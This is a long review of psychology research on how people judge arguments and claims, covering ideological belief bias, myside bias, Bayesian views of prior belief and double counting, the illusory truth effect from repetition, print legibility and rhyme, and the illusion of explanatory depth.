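Calvillo, Swan and Rutchick (2020), in *Ideological belief bias with political syllogisms*, found a similar bias in two experiments. The largest study in *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* gives a clearer idea of the bias's size. In that study, 439 US residents judged 24 syllogisms, half of them political, with a nonsense word linking the premises. In one invalid example, all enrichments to the U.S. are vefs and all vefs are immigrants, so all immigrants are an enrichment to the U.S. The table shows the share of arguments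 that people at each end of the political scale accepted.

| Participants | Valid, liberal conclusion | Valid, conservative conclusion | Invalid, liberal conclusion | Invalid, conservative conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very liberal (43 people) | 87% | 74% | 60% | 48% |
| Very conservative (39 people) | 74% | 91% | 41% | 60% |

Both groups accepted 60% of the invalid arguments for their own side, and 12 to 19 percentage points fewer of the invalid arguments for the other side. Paying participants for correct answers did not remove the bias, either here or in the smaller preregistered study by the same researchers.

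The neutral syllogisms in the same study had plainly true or false conclusions, such as "all steel hammers are hard" or "all steel hammers are soft". Participants accepted 60% of the invalid ones when the conclusion was true and 33% when it was false, a gap of 27 points. Belief bias also affected the political syllogisms in this study, but less than the neutral ones. One likely reason is that nobody thinks steel hammers are soft, whereas someone who is very liberal may still partly agree with a particular conservative conclusion.

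### Everyday arguments

In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) asked 152 Americans how strongly they believed eight political claims, then had them rate a 75-word argument about each. Some arguments were good, mostly adapted from a nonpartisan debate website. Others were inconsistent, with a statement against the conclusion placed between statements supporting it, and others relied on a public figure's endorsement. Participants rated the good arguments highest and the endorsements lowest, but they also preferred arguments that agreed with their beliefs. In an earlier experiment by the same group, belief affected ratings about 2.5 times as much as argument quality did.

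In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (2025), Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues repeated the task with 112 people and a six-point rating scale. People rated good arguments 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones. Those who thought a claim extremely true rated arguments for it about 1.2 points higher than those who thought it extremely false did. Belief did not detectably affect how well people told good arguments from inconsistent ones, which resembles the signal detection results for syllogisms.

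Comparing 1.2 with 0.68 requires some care because 1.2 is the difference between the two ends of the belief scale, while 0.68 reflects a moderate difference in argument quality. Two people who differ by two points in belief would differ by about 0.4 in their ratings, which is less than the effect of quality. Even the inconsistent arguments contained good evidence, and weaker ones would have made quality look more important.

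The 2025 experiment also tested a possible cause. An argument people agree with might remind them of other supporting facts, which they then credit to the argument. If so, they should later falsely remember reading supporting statements in it. A surprise memory test did not consistently show this.

### Belief bias and myside bias

Myside bias is the favouring of arguments for one's own side. It usually coincides with belief bias, because people tend to believe what their side says, but either can occur without the other. "All roses are flowers" is believable but belongs to no side. A party's supporter may believe that its leader broke a promise and still resent an argument that proves it. One example of myside bias in Quillette's *The Bias That Divides Us* (2019) is that people judge the same bad act less harshly when a member of their own group commits it. Loyalty could explain this even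 if people believed the same facts in both cases.

*Simple Logic Warnings Improve Climate Argumentation Across Prior Beliefs and Political Identities* reports three preregistered studies, with 3,000 participants in total, that tried to separate the effects of prior belief, partisanship and logic. The researchers varied the logic of climate arguments independently of which side they supported. In neutral contexts, prior belief affected judgements most, while partisanship and logic had smaller effects. When partisan attacks surrounded the arguments, participants relied less on their prior beliefs and gave lower ratings to arguments they agreed with, and partisan bias did not increase. On this evidence, much of the apparent partisan loyalty is ordinary belief bias. A brief warning that an argument might contain a fallacy helped people tell weak arguments from strong ones.

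Reasoning ability protects people from this bias less than one might expect. More reflective people showed a smaller effect of belief on neutral syllogisms, but *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* reports that the size of myside bias has very little to do with intelligence. In the experiments by Calvillo and colleagues, reflective people judged political syllogisms more accurately overall but were no less biased by their politics. In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) found that ideological bias in how Germans judge factual claims about climate and migration was distinct from education and political knowledge. Some researchers have suggested that skilled reasoners are more biased because they are better at defending what they already think. A larger preregistered replication did not reproduce a well-known result of this kind for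 people who are good with numbers.

### Doubt about the conclusion as a sign of a hidden flaw

The following "proof" that 2 = 1 shows why it can be reasonable to let belief in a conclusion influence how we judge an argument. Let a and b be the same nonzero number. Then a² = ab, and subtracting b² from both sides gives a² − b² = ab − b². Factoring gives (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Dividing by a − b leaves a + b = b, so 2b = b and 2 = 1.

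Readers know that this argument contains a mistake before they find the division by a − b, which is zero. No sound argument has a false conclusion, so either a premise is false or a step is invalid. The philosopher G. E. Moore answered sceptics about the external world in a similar way, by saying he was surer that he had hands than he was of the premises in any argument against it.

Weaker doubts have the same effect to a lesser degree. Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a friend near Berkeley who reports seeing a coyote, which is easy to believe, and then a polar bear. Both reports rest on the same evidence, the friend's word, but it makes sense to discount the second heavily.

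Suppose that 80% of plausible-looking arguments for true conclusions are sound. None of those for false conclusions can be. Suppose also that plausible-looking arguments turn up equally often for true and false conclusions, so that meeting one is no evidence either way. For a reader who cannot check the steps,

P(sound) = 0.8 × P(conclusion true).

A reader who thinks the conclusion is 90% likely to be true should think the argument is 72% likely to be sound, while a reader who thinks the conclusion is only 10% likely should put soundness at 8%. They disagree about the same text because they started with different beliefs, and neither has reasoned badly from those beliefs.

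This defence does not cover the syllogism experiments, because participants had to judge validity, and a valid argument can have a false conclusion. The experimenters had also made believable conclusions equally common among valid and invalid arguments, so belief gave no clue to the right answer. Participants may have been using a habit that works well elsewhere, but it led them to answer a different question from the one they were asked.

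The defence works better for everyday arguments. Deans-Browne and colleagues point out that informal arguments like theirs are all invalid by the logician's standard, since the evidence makes the conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it. The size of that increase can depend on what else the reader knows. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues cite a Bayesian model in which prior belief should affect how good an argument seems, and conclude that such an effect need not be irrational. Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about this. In a book review on the website Social Epistemology, the philosopher Neil Levy calls myside bias a "supposed" bias. The book's author, the psychologist Keith Stanovich, published a reply on the same site.

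### Counting a belief twice

The trouble starts when readers use belief to grade an argument and then treat the grade as new support for the belief. Take the reader who gives the conclusion 90% and soundness 72%. It is tempting to reason that there is a 72% chance that the argument proves the conclusion, and otherwise the chance is still 90%:

0.72 + 0.28 × 0.90 = 0.97.

But the chance does not stay at 90% if the argument is unsound. Sound arguments account for 72 of the 90 percentage points, which leaves 18 points spread over the remaining 28% of cases. The right figure for an unsound argument is therefore 0.18 / 0.28 = 64%, and the total is

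0.72 + 0.28 × 0.64 = 0.90.

The reader should be as confident as before, because these arguments turn up equally often for true and false conclusions. Someone who makes the mistake with a second such argument will reach 99.4% confidence without having learned anything.

Baccini and Hartmann (2022), in *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, offer a Bayesian model of biased readers that shows where double counting can lead. Let x be the probability of the argument if the conclusion is false, divided by its probability if the conclusion is true. An argument with x below 1 supports the conclusion, one with x above 1 counts against it, and one with x = 1 is worthless. A biased reader who gives the conclusion a prior probability b replaces x with

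x′ = 2x(1 − b)^γ / (b^γ + (1 − b)^γ),

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how belief distorts x. A reader with b = 0.5 has no bias, since x′ = x. The table shows what happens with γ = 0.5.

| Reader | Before the argument | After a supporting argument (x = 0.5), unbiased | After a supporting argument (x = 0.5), biased | After a worthless argument (x = 1), unbiased | After a worthless argument (x = 1), biased |
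|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 90% | 95% | 97% | 90% | 95% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 18% | 13% | 10% | 7% |

The biased believer and the biased sceptic move further apart after reading an argument that should not have changed either's belief. The order of arguments also affects where a biased reader ends up. Suppose an undecided reader sees one argument for the conclusion (x = 0.5) and an equally strong one against it (x = 2). An unbiased reader ends at 50% in either order, but the biased reader ends at about 55% if the supporting argument comes first and 46% if it comes second.

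Baccini and Hartmann nevertheless think that this way of updating can be rational. In their account, the reader learns both the argument and that the conclusion fits with the reader's other beliefs. If that fit is further evidence for the conclusion, it justifies a larger change. The obvious objection is that the reader's other beliefs already helped to determine b. Baccini and Hartmann accept this, but say it matters whether the conclusion fits those beliefs in light of the argument. That could be new information if the argument connects the conclusion to something the reader had never linked with it. But on a subject like abortion, most adults worked out long ago how the conclusion fits with their other beliefs, so it would be a mistake to count the fit again.

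The rating experiments measure how good an argument seems, so they do not settle whether people count their beliefs twice. A believer could reasonably rate an argument highly without becoming any more confident in its conclusion.

### Extreme conclusions

Disbelief in a conclusion is most useful when the argument for it is too hard for the reader to evaluate. Suppose someone reads 1,000 plausible-looking arguments, each for a conclusion with a 1% chance of being true. About ten of the conclusions will be true. If eight of the arguments are sound, a reader who rejects all 1,000 loses those eight but avoids 992 unsound ones without having to find a flaw in any of them.

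Under this policy, the reader discards eight sound arguments, which could matter a great deal if one of them warns of a disaster. If the reader's doubts are misplaced and 200 of the conclusions are true, the reader discards 160 sound arguments under the same policy, and following it would not reveal the error.

Checking the steps offers a way out. Suppose a careful check catches 90% of unsound arguments and never rejects a sound one. For the sceptic who started at 8%, an argument that passes has a

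0.08 / (0.08 + 0.1 × 0.92) = 47%

chance of being sound. With a conclusion that started at 1%, passing the check raises soundness from 0.8% to only about 7%. A second, independent check of the same quality would raise it to about 45%. A sceptic can therefore be right to remain unconvinced by an extreme argument after failing to find anything wrong with it, but should become less sceptical as more people check it and find nothing.

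*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that participants spent longer examining arguments they disagreed with, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker. Some of this is sensible, since these arguments are more likely to contain a flaw. But a reader determined to refute an argument may reject a sound one, which the check described above never does. Arguments that readers agree with also need checking, because 28% of those the believer meets in the earlier example are unsound.

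Researchers also disagree about whether good arguments can overcome strong disbelief. Baccini and Hartmann's model predicts that the more firmly people believe something, the stronger an opposing argument must be to change their minds. They contrast this with Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's view that people can accept good arguments even against their own position, and they regard the question as open.

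### Chains of believable steps

An argument for an extreme conclusion may not look extreme until the end. Suppose it has ten steps, and the reader gives each one a 95% chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A reader who treats each step as certain will reach the end with no doubts, although there is about a 40% chance that at least one step is wrong.

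A reader who remembers how unlikely the conclusion seemed can also reason backwards. If the ten steps together guarantee the conclusion, the chance that all of them are right cannot be higher than the chance that the conclusion is true. Someone who gives the conclusion a 1% chance must therefore think it at least 99% likely that some step is wrong. As little as 10% doubt about each of the ten steps can be enough for that. The reader may find every step quite believable, have no idea which one is wrong, and still reasonably reject the argument. With a hundred steps, about 1% doubt about each can be enough, so the flaw in a long argument can be very hard to find.

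But nobody can consistently assign a probability of 95% to each of the ten steps and 1% to the conclusion. Either some step is less certain than it looked or the conclusion is more likely than it seemed, and logic alone does not determine which. The chain will persuade a reader who doubts the conclusion only if the reader always trusts the steps and never treats that doubt as evidence against them.

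There appears to be little direct evidence on how often this happens. In the 1983 syllogism recordings, participants who started from the premises rejected the valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion much less often than those who talked only about the conclusion. This suggests that leading readers through the premises first could weaken their disbelief. But the participants chose their own approach, and those who started from the premises may have been better reasoners.

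Slippery slope arguments also depend on a chain, in which a small, harmless change leads step by step to something terrible. Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch (2025), in *And the next thing you know*, report 15 studies in which conservatives consistently endorsed such arguments more than liberals did. Accepting a slippery slope argument does not require approving of the outcome, because the argument uses an alarming outcome as a reason to refuse the first step.

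## Processing fluency: repetition, legible print and rhyme

Belief in a conclusion can sway only evaluators who have an opinion about it. Many arguments rest on claims that most readers have no opinion about, such as how many bridges a city has or what a nutrient does for the nerves. Psychologists have proposed that people then rely on processing fluency, which is how easy something feels to perceive, read or understand, and judge claims true when they are easy to process.

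*Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of fluency. Perceptual fluency is the ease of making out the words, which depends on factors such as the print or the speaker's accent. Conceptual fluency is the ease of grasping what the words mean, which depends on how complex the message is and what the reader already knows. Repetition increases both. Schwarz argues that people notice how easy or hard a text is to process, but not why. A text can be hard to follow because the reader is tired, the light is poor or the argument makes no sense, and the difficulty feels much the same. A reader may therefore doubt a claim only because the print is hard to read. People who realise that the ease or difficulty has an irrelevant cause give it less weight.

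### Why ease might be a sign of truth

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, defend treating ease of processing as a sign that a statement is true. They argue that a fact has one true version and many false ones. People should therefore hear the correct height of the Great Pyramid, for example, more often than any particular wrong figure, and so come to process it more easily. Statements that fit together are also easier to process than statements that don't, and a set of statements that contradict one another must include at least one falsehood.

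They also give a Bayesian argument, which covers only statements that a person has met before:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) P(true) / [P(fluent | true) P(true) + P(fluent | false) P(false)].

Reber and Unkelbach assume that meeting a statement makes it easier to process whether or not it is true. P(fluent | true) and P(fluent | false) are then equal and cancel out, which leaves P(true). If 90% of the statements people have met are true, so are 90% of the fluent ones. In an experiment they cite, people called about 59% of repeated statements true. Rounding this to 60%, people who did the same in a world where 90% of such statements are true would be right

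0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%

of the time, which is better than guessing.

But the cancellation also weakens the argument. Ease is evidence of truth only if true statements feel easy more often than false ones do. Here they do not, so the 90% comes entirely from the assumption that most of what people hear is true. Someone who ignored ease and believed everything they had heard before would also be right 90% of the time. The points about the pyramid and coherence give reasons to expect true statements to feel easier, but Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that they do.

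One of their reviewers contributed a calculation that covers all possible statements, including those a person has never come across. Suppose that one statement in 1,000 is true, and that a third of the true statements but only one in 1,000 of the false ones feel fluent. A fluent statement then has about a 25% chance of being true, which is 250 times the chance for statements in general, but a reader who believed every fluent statement would still be wrong about three times out of four.

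*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival explanation of why repetition makes claims seem true, called the referential account. In this account, a statement about lithium activates the reader's memories about lithium and metals. Repetition strengthens the connections between these memories, and people judge a statement true if the connections form a coherent whole. Repeating the same concepts is not enough to make a statement seem true if the repetitions connect them in contradictory ways.

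Ye and colleagues treat the two accounts as compatible, but the accounts lead to different predictions. If ease itself makes a claim seem true, clear print and rhyme should have a similar effect to repetition. If the effect depends on connections in memory, clear print should make no difference, because it adds no information about lithium.

### Repetition

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to rate a repeated statement as truer than a new one. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated it in 1977. Their participants rated the truth of 40 statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false, such as one that dated the founding of the People's Republic of China to 1947 instead of 1949. In a later session they rated 40 statements, 20 of which they had heard before. They rated the repeated statements as truer, including the false ones.

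Repeating even part of a claim can make it seem truer. *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments* (Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques, 2009) describes an experiment in which people were more likely to believe a claim about the length of the Statue of Liberty's right arm if they had earlier seen the words "Statue of Liberty". In another experiment it describes, participants heard statements from a man they knew always lied, and later rated those statements as truer than ones they had never heard.

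Ye and colleagues pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies had found larger effects than big ones, which suggests that some negative results are missing. To correct for this, they estimated the effect that a perfectly precise study would find as g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). With an effect of that size, a random repeated statement outscores a random new one about 60% of the time.

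Many of the original papers left out statistics needed for this calculation, so Ye and colleagues estimated them. The result stayed between 0.35 and 0.44 whether they used the lowest or highest plausible values. A bigger concern is that they rated only 43 of the 182 studies as having a low risk of bias, mainly because few of the others were preregistered. But the less rigorous studies did not find significantly different effects.

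The effect also varies a lot around the average. The estimates by Ye and colleagues imply that the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.45 across comparisons. If the true effects are normally distributed, repetition makes statements seem less true in about one comparison in five. The table shows some of the conditions that matter, but its estimates do not adjust for other differences between the studies.

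| Condition | g | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| People first read or heard the statements passively | 0.47 | 73 |
| People first made an unrelated judgement, such as how interesting each statement was | 0.42 | 213 |
| People first judged whether each statement was true | 0.10 | 78 |
| Trivia and other standard statements | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| No sign of whether the statement was true | 0.43 | 287 |
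| A sign that the statement was false | −0.18 | 40 |
| The same people rated repeated and new statements | 0.38 | 361 |
| Different people rated repeated and new statements | 0.17 | 5 |

Repetition increased belief in false statements about as much as in true ones. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. Information about a particular statement could reverse the effect, and telling people afterwards that it was false worked best (g = −1.12, from seven effect sizes). Attaching a label such as "disputed" had no reliable effect.

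The last row of the table matters for evaluators who see only one argument. Schwarz argues that people notice changes in how easy something is to process more than they notice constant ease, so repetition should have less effect on people who see only repeated statements or only new ones. The estimate of 0.17 is consistent with this, but it is based on five effect sizes, and its confidence interval of −0.28 to 0.61 is too wide to confirm the prediction.

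### Judging a claim the first time

Judging truth at the first encounter cut the effect to 0.10, which is not significantly different from zero. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) reports the same contrast in two large experiments. Participants saw 60 statements about products from invented brands, most of them labelled as advertising or as the result of a scientific study. After about a minute of arithmetic, they rated the truth of these statements and 60 new ones.

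In the first experiment, 527 people only read the statements at first, and later rated the repeated ones as truer. Whether a statement had carried the advertising label or the study label made no significant difference. In the second experiment, 519 people rated the truth of each statement when they first saw it. They later rated repeated and new statements about equally, and were slightly more sceptical of the ones from advertisements. Bell and colleagues suggest that people sometimes remember their first verdict and rely on it instead of on how familiar the statement feels.

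The two groups took part in separate experiments, so the comparison is not randomised, but it agrees with the pooled results. The protection doesn't last. In an earlier study that Bell and colleagues cite, the illusory truth effect had returned after a week, even though people had judged the statements when they first saw them.

People who rate an argument's quality probably judge its claims as they read, which may partly protect them from being swayed by claims the argument repeats. This doesn't protect them from a claim they read elsewhere the week before without much thought.

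### Conspiracy theories, delays and many repetitions

An earlier study found that repetition raised belief in trivia about four times as much as belief in conspiracy theories. But its participants also found the conspiracy theories less plausible to begin with, and repetition tends to have little effect on claims that people find very implausible. In a preregistered replication, *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) therefore matched each conspiracy theory with an equally plausible false trivia statement. For instance, they paired a claim about mind-control devices in vaccines with the claim that a hurricane is a cyclone over land.

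The 296 participants first rated how interesting 36 of the statements were, then rated the truth of all 72 from 1 to 6. Repetition raised the average truth rating from 2.83 to 2.91 for conspiracy theories and from 2.80 to 2.95 for trivia. Both increases were small but statistically significant. Bowes and Fazio conclude that the effect does not differ meaningfully between the two kinds of statement, but the evidence for that is weak. One of their analyses found a slightly larger effect for trivia, and a Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" by less than two to one. The effect of repetition did not detectably depend on how reflective participants were.

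Statements seem truer the more often people see them, but with diminishing returns. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found the largest gain at the second encounter. Very heavy repetition can backfire if people start to see it as an attempt to persuade them. *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021), a preregistered study, tested people immediately and after a day, a week and a month. The effect of repetition was present each time but shrank as the delay grew.

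### Whether repetition makes people worse at telling true from false

Repetition, like belief, could make people worse at telling good claims from bad ones, or just more willing to accept any claim. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, compare two models with three parameters. K is the probability that people know the answer, F is the probability that they say "true" because of repetition, and G is the probability that they guess "true" if neither applies.

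In the knowledge-first model, people rely on repetition only when they don't know the answer. The probabilities of saying "true" are

P("true" | true) = K + (1 − K)F + (1 − K)(1 − F)G
P("true" | false) = (1 − K)F + (1 − K)(1 − F)G,

and the difference between them is K, whatever F is. In the repetition-first model, people use their knowledge only if repetition has not already decided the matter:

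P("true" | true) = F + (1 − F)K + (1 − F)(1 − K)G
P("true" | false) = F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G.

The difference is now (1 − F)K, which shrinks as F grows.

Suppose people know 40% of the answers and guess "true" half the time, and that repetition raises F from 0 to 0.2. With new statements, both models predict that people accept 70% of the true statements and 30% of the false ones. With repeated statements, both predict 76% for the true ones, but acceptance of the false ones rises to 36% if knowledge comes first and to 44% if repetition comes first. In the repetition-first model, people therefore accept some statements they know to be false.

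Earlier studies favoured the repetition-first model, and so did the three experiments by Schmidt and Heck. But the knowledge-first model can also fit the results if it allows for people knowing more about true statements than about false ones, or the reverse. This assumption is plausible, so it is still unclear which model is right.

Repetition can count against a statement as well as for it. Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020), in *Repetition increases both the perceived truth and fakeness of information*, found that repetition also made people more likely to think a statement was used as fake news on social media. Programming errors had affected the original experiments, but Béna, Corneille and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Tests Replicate Corneille et al.’s (2020) Fake News*, corrected the errors and obtained the same result in two preregistered replications with 540 people. People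 seem to take repetition as a sign of whatever usually goes with it, which is truth in most settings but can be fakeness when the question is about fake news.

### Clear print

Legibility tests the fluency theory better than repetition does, because clearer print can make a statement easier to read without adding to what the reader remembers. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in easily visible colours, such as blue and red, and others were in fainter ones, such as yellow and light blue. Students judged the clear statements true more often than the faint ones. According to *Processing of veracity cues* (2025), they judged the faint statements true at about the rate expected from chance, and the clear ones more often than chance. The effect was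 small (d ≈ 0.13), equivalent to a 54% chance that a clear statement scores higher than a faint one.

Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke proposed in 2008 that surprise strengthens the effect of clear print on belief. In their experiment, clear print increased belief most when the statement followed a series of fainter ones. This could explain why print contrast has little effect in ordinary reading, where nearly all print is legible and readers rarely notice the ease.

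Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tried to reproduce the effect of print contrast on truth judgments in two online studies, one of them preregistered. They varied how many statements in a row appeared in high or low contrast, to make some changes in contrast more surprising than others. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the print made reading easier, but they did not rate those statements as truer, whether or not the change was unexpected. Aktepe and Heck then combined their results with those already published and concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

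The faster reading shows that the manipulation did change how easily people read, which rules out the most obvious explanation for a failed replication. The original effect may still depend on people consciously feeling the ease, or on the setting. Online participants use their own screens, although Aktepe and Heck had people calibrate the colours first in one condition. Even if the original effect is real, it is about a third as large as the effect of repetition.

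These results fit the referential account better than the simplest version of the fluency theory, in which any kind of ease makes a claim seem truer. A compromise is that the kind of ease must suit the question being asked. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, found that ease of understanding affects judgements of truth more than ease of seeing does.

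One older experiment is difficult to explain unless clear print and repetition produce a common feeling of ease. As Reber and Unkelbach describe it, participants first judged simple statements they already knew to be true or false. For some participants, all the statements in clear print were false and all those in faint print were true. These participants later became less likely to believe statements that were easy to process, even when the ease came from repetition instead of print. The finding would be more convincing if print contrast had a better record of influencing judgments of truth.

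### Rhyme and concrete wording

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) tested whether rhyme makes a saying seem truer. They used sayings their participants did not know, since a familiar saying could seem truer just because people had heard it before. For each saying, they replaced a rhyming word with another of similar meaning, so "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" became "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". People rated the rhyming versions as more accurate descriptions of human behaviour. The difference shrank when the researchers told them to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning.

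This fits the idea that people discount ease once they know where it comes from. A simpler explanation is that people asked how accurate a proverb is may partly rate how good it is as a proverb, and a reminder to ignore the style would correct that. The replacement word may also be slightly worse for reasons unrelated to rhyme, because the original author chose the first word with care.

The rhyme effect has a much weaker replication record than the repetition effect. Filkuková and Klempe found in 2013 that people preferred rhyming advertising slogans to non-rhyming versions and thought them more trustworthy. This extends the result to new materials, but slogans have little factual content and are written to please. Few arguments rhyme, so even a dependable effect would apply mostly to a slogan or a closing line.

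Concrete wording would be more useful to a writer, because almost any claim can be worded concretely. Hansen and Wänke reported in 2010 that people were more likely to believe trivia statements written in concrete language. For example, saying that "one can count" the most bridges in Europe in Hamburg is more concrete than calling Hamburg the European "record holder" for bridges. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons published a preregistered replication in 2019, with about 250 people in person and slightly fewer online. They found effects of 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations, neither of which was significantly different from zero. A very small effect may still exist, but the original study greatly overestimated it.

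### From single claims to arguments

Nearly all of this research concerns single statements, but ease of processing can affect how people judge an argument in more than one way. Familiar premises may seem truer, which would make an unsound argument look sound even to someone who checks the logic correctly. A familiar conclusion may seem more believable, which would produce belief bias. If the whole argument is easy to follow, its steps may seem to fit together better than they do.

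Small increases in the chance that a reader accepts each premise can add up. Suppose an argument needs five doubtful premises, and repetition raises the chance of accepting each one from 50% to 59%. If the reader judges them independently, the chance of accepting all five more than doubles, from 3% to 7%, though the reader will still usually reject at least one. Real judgements about the premises of one argument are not independent, which would make the relative gain smaller.

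The effect of repetition through belief in the conclusion looks much weaker. Bowes and Fazio found that one repetition raised the perceived truth of trivia by 0.15 points, or 3% of the length of the scale. In the 2025 experiment by Deans-Browne and colleagues, argument ratings were about 1.2 points higher at the top of the belief scale than at the bottom, so a 3% shift in belief would raise a rating by less than 0.04 points on a six-point scale. This is only a rough estimate because it assumes that a belief strengthened by repetition affects ratings in the same way as one people have held for years.

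How easy an argument is to follow gives some evidence of whether its steps are sound. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) notes that a coherent, valid argument is easier to understand than an incoherent one, so a reader who gets lost may have found a real gap. But a writer can also make an argument easy to follow by leaving out the step that fails.

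Moons and colleagues tested repetition on arguments directly. In their first experiment, 39 women at the University of California, Santa Barbara read either strong or weak arguments for introducing comprehensive exams, which students generally oppose. Half were told that the plan was for their own university, and half that it was for a distant one. The women first saw some of the arguments once, for six seconds each, then rated their agreement with these and with new ones on a scale from 1 to 7.

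Women who had no stake in the matter agreed more with repeated arguments than with new ones (4.57 against 3.78), whether the arguments were weak or strong. Among women with a stake, repetition raised agreement with strong arguments (from 4.32 to 5.17) but not with weak ones (3.34 to 3.20). A second experiment, in which 52 students each read both weak and strong arguments, gave a similar pattern. Moons and colleagues conclude that familiarity always makes people more inclined to agree, but that careful readers also notice the flaws in a weak argument, which cancels the effect.

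This is encouraging for anyone who asks evaluators to read carefully, but the evidence is thin. In the first experiment, the result for weak arguments among women with a stake comes from about ten people. In both experiments, the key statistical test barely reached significance.

Moons and colleagues' analysis of their second experiment also supports the conclusion less well than the ratings do. They counted each response as agreement or disagreement and applied a model with the same equations as the one Klauer and colleagues used for belief bias. In this model, readers detect an argument's quality with probability C. When they fail to, they agree with probability F because the argument feels familiar. Having a stake in the matter raised C from 0.16 to 0.32, and repetition raised F from 0.56 to 0.67. With C at 0.32, the model implies that repetition raises agreement by 8 percentage points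 for both weak arguments (from 38% to 46%) and strong ones (from 70% to 78%). So in this analysis, readers with a stake in the matter still detect more of the weak arguments, but repetition makes them more likely to agree with the ones they miss.

Other experiments also gave conflicting results for weak arguments. Moons and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which repetition reduced agreement with weak arguments, perhaps because the second reading gave people another chance to notice the flaws. Garcia-Marques and Mackie (2001), in *The Feeling of Familiarity as a Regulator of Persuasive Processing*, found that people new to a message changed their attitudes more in response to strong arguments than weak ones, but people familiar with it through repetition did not. If familiarity makes people read less carefully, it not only adds a little to every argument's rating but also removes the advantage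 that good arguments normally have.

### Hard-to-read print as a remedy

Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues proposed in 2007 that difficulty makes people more critical, because they take it as a warning that their first answer may be wrong and so think harder. In their best-known experiment, students who read the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the widgets puzzle, in small grey print made fewer mistakes than students who read it in normal print. In another, 41 people judged syllogisms, and those given the hard-to-read version did better on the moderately difficult ones (d ≈ 0.64).

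Neither result has replicated. In 2015, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled the original puzzle experiment with 16 replication attempts and found that hard-to-read print had no effect on how many people solved the puzzles. Many Labs 2, the replication project described earlier, repeated the syllogism experiment with almost 7,000 people and found a difference of d = −0.03, very slightly in favour of the easy print.

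These replications counted correct answers, a measure that can miss a change in how readily people say "valid". In *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014) therefore used the signal detection methods used for belief bias to separate accuracy from response bias. Seventy-six students at Plymouth University judged 64 syllogisms each and rated their confidence in every answer. Half read the syllogisms in a plain black font and half in a light grey italic script.

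The hard-to-read script made people less accurate. Their discriminability, on a measure similar to d′, was 0.51 for the script and 0.92 for the plain font. This means a randomly chosen valid argument seemed stronger than a randomly chosen invalid one 64% of the time in the script and 74% in the plain font. The script did not significantly reduce the effect of belief on people's answers.

The script font also removed the more able students' advantage on conclusions they found unbelievable. In the plain font, their discriminability was 1.48 for unbelievable conclusions and 1.00 for believable ones. In the script, the figures were 0.76 and 0.74. Trippas and colleagues suggest that deciphering the text used up effort the students would otherwise have put into looking for flaws.

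The finding that hard-to-read print harms reasoning comes from one study of 76 people, and the statistical evidence is moderate. An earlier study by Thompson and others found no effect, and Many Labs 2 found a difference close to zero. Mildly difficult print probably does almost nothing to people's reasoning, while print that is very hard to read may make it worse. Difficulty can even help an argument, since some readers are impressed by what they cannot follow.

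## The illusion of explanatory depth: overrating one's own understanding

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to overrate how well they can explain how something works, until they try. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it in 2002, after asking people how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and can openers. Readers of an argument also have to judge their own understanding, and those who are too easily satisfied may accept an argument they could not explain to anyone else.

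### The original experiments

Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, the experiment then had four steps:

1. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items.
2. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step caused the next.
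3. They answered a question about each of the four that required knowledge of the mechanism. For a helicopter, this might be how it goes from hovering to flying forwards.
4. They read an expert's explanation.

After each of the last three steps, participants rated their understanding of the four items again. Their ratings fell after they tried to write an explanation. The first experiment had only 16 participants, all Yale students, but Rozenblit and Keil later tested students from less selective universities, and other researchers have reported the illusion in children and experts.

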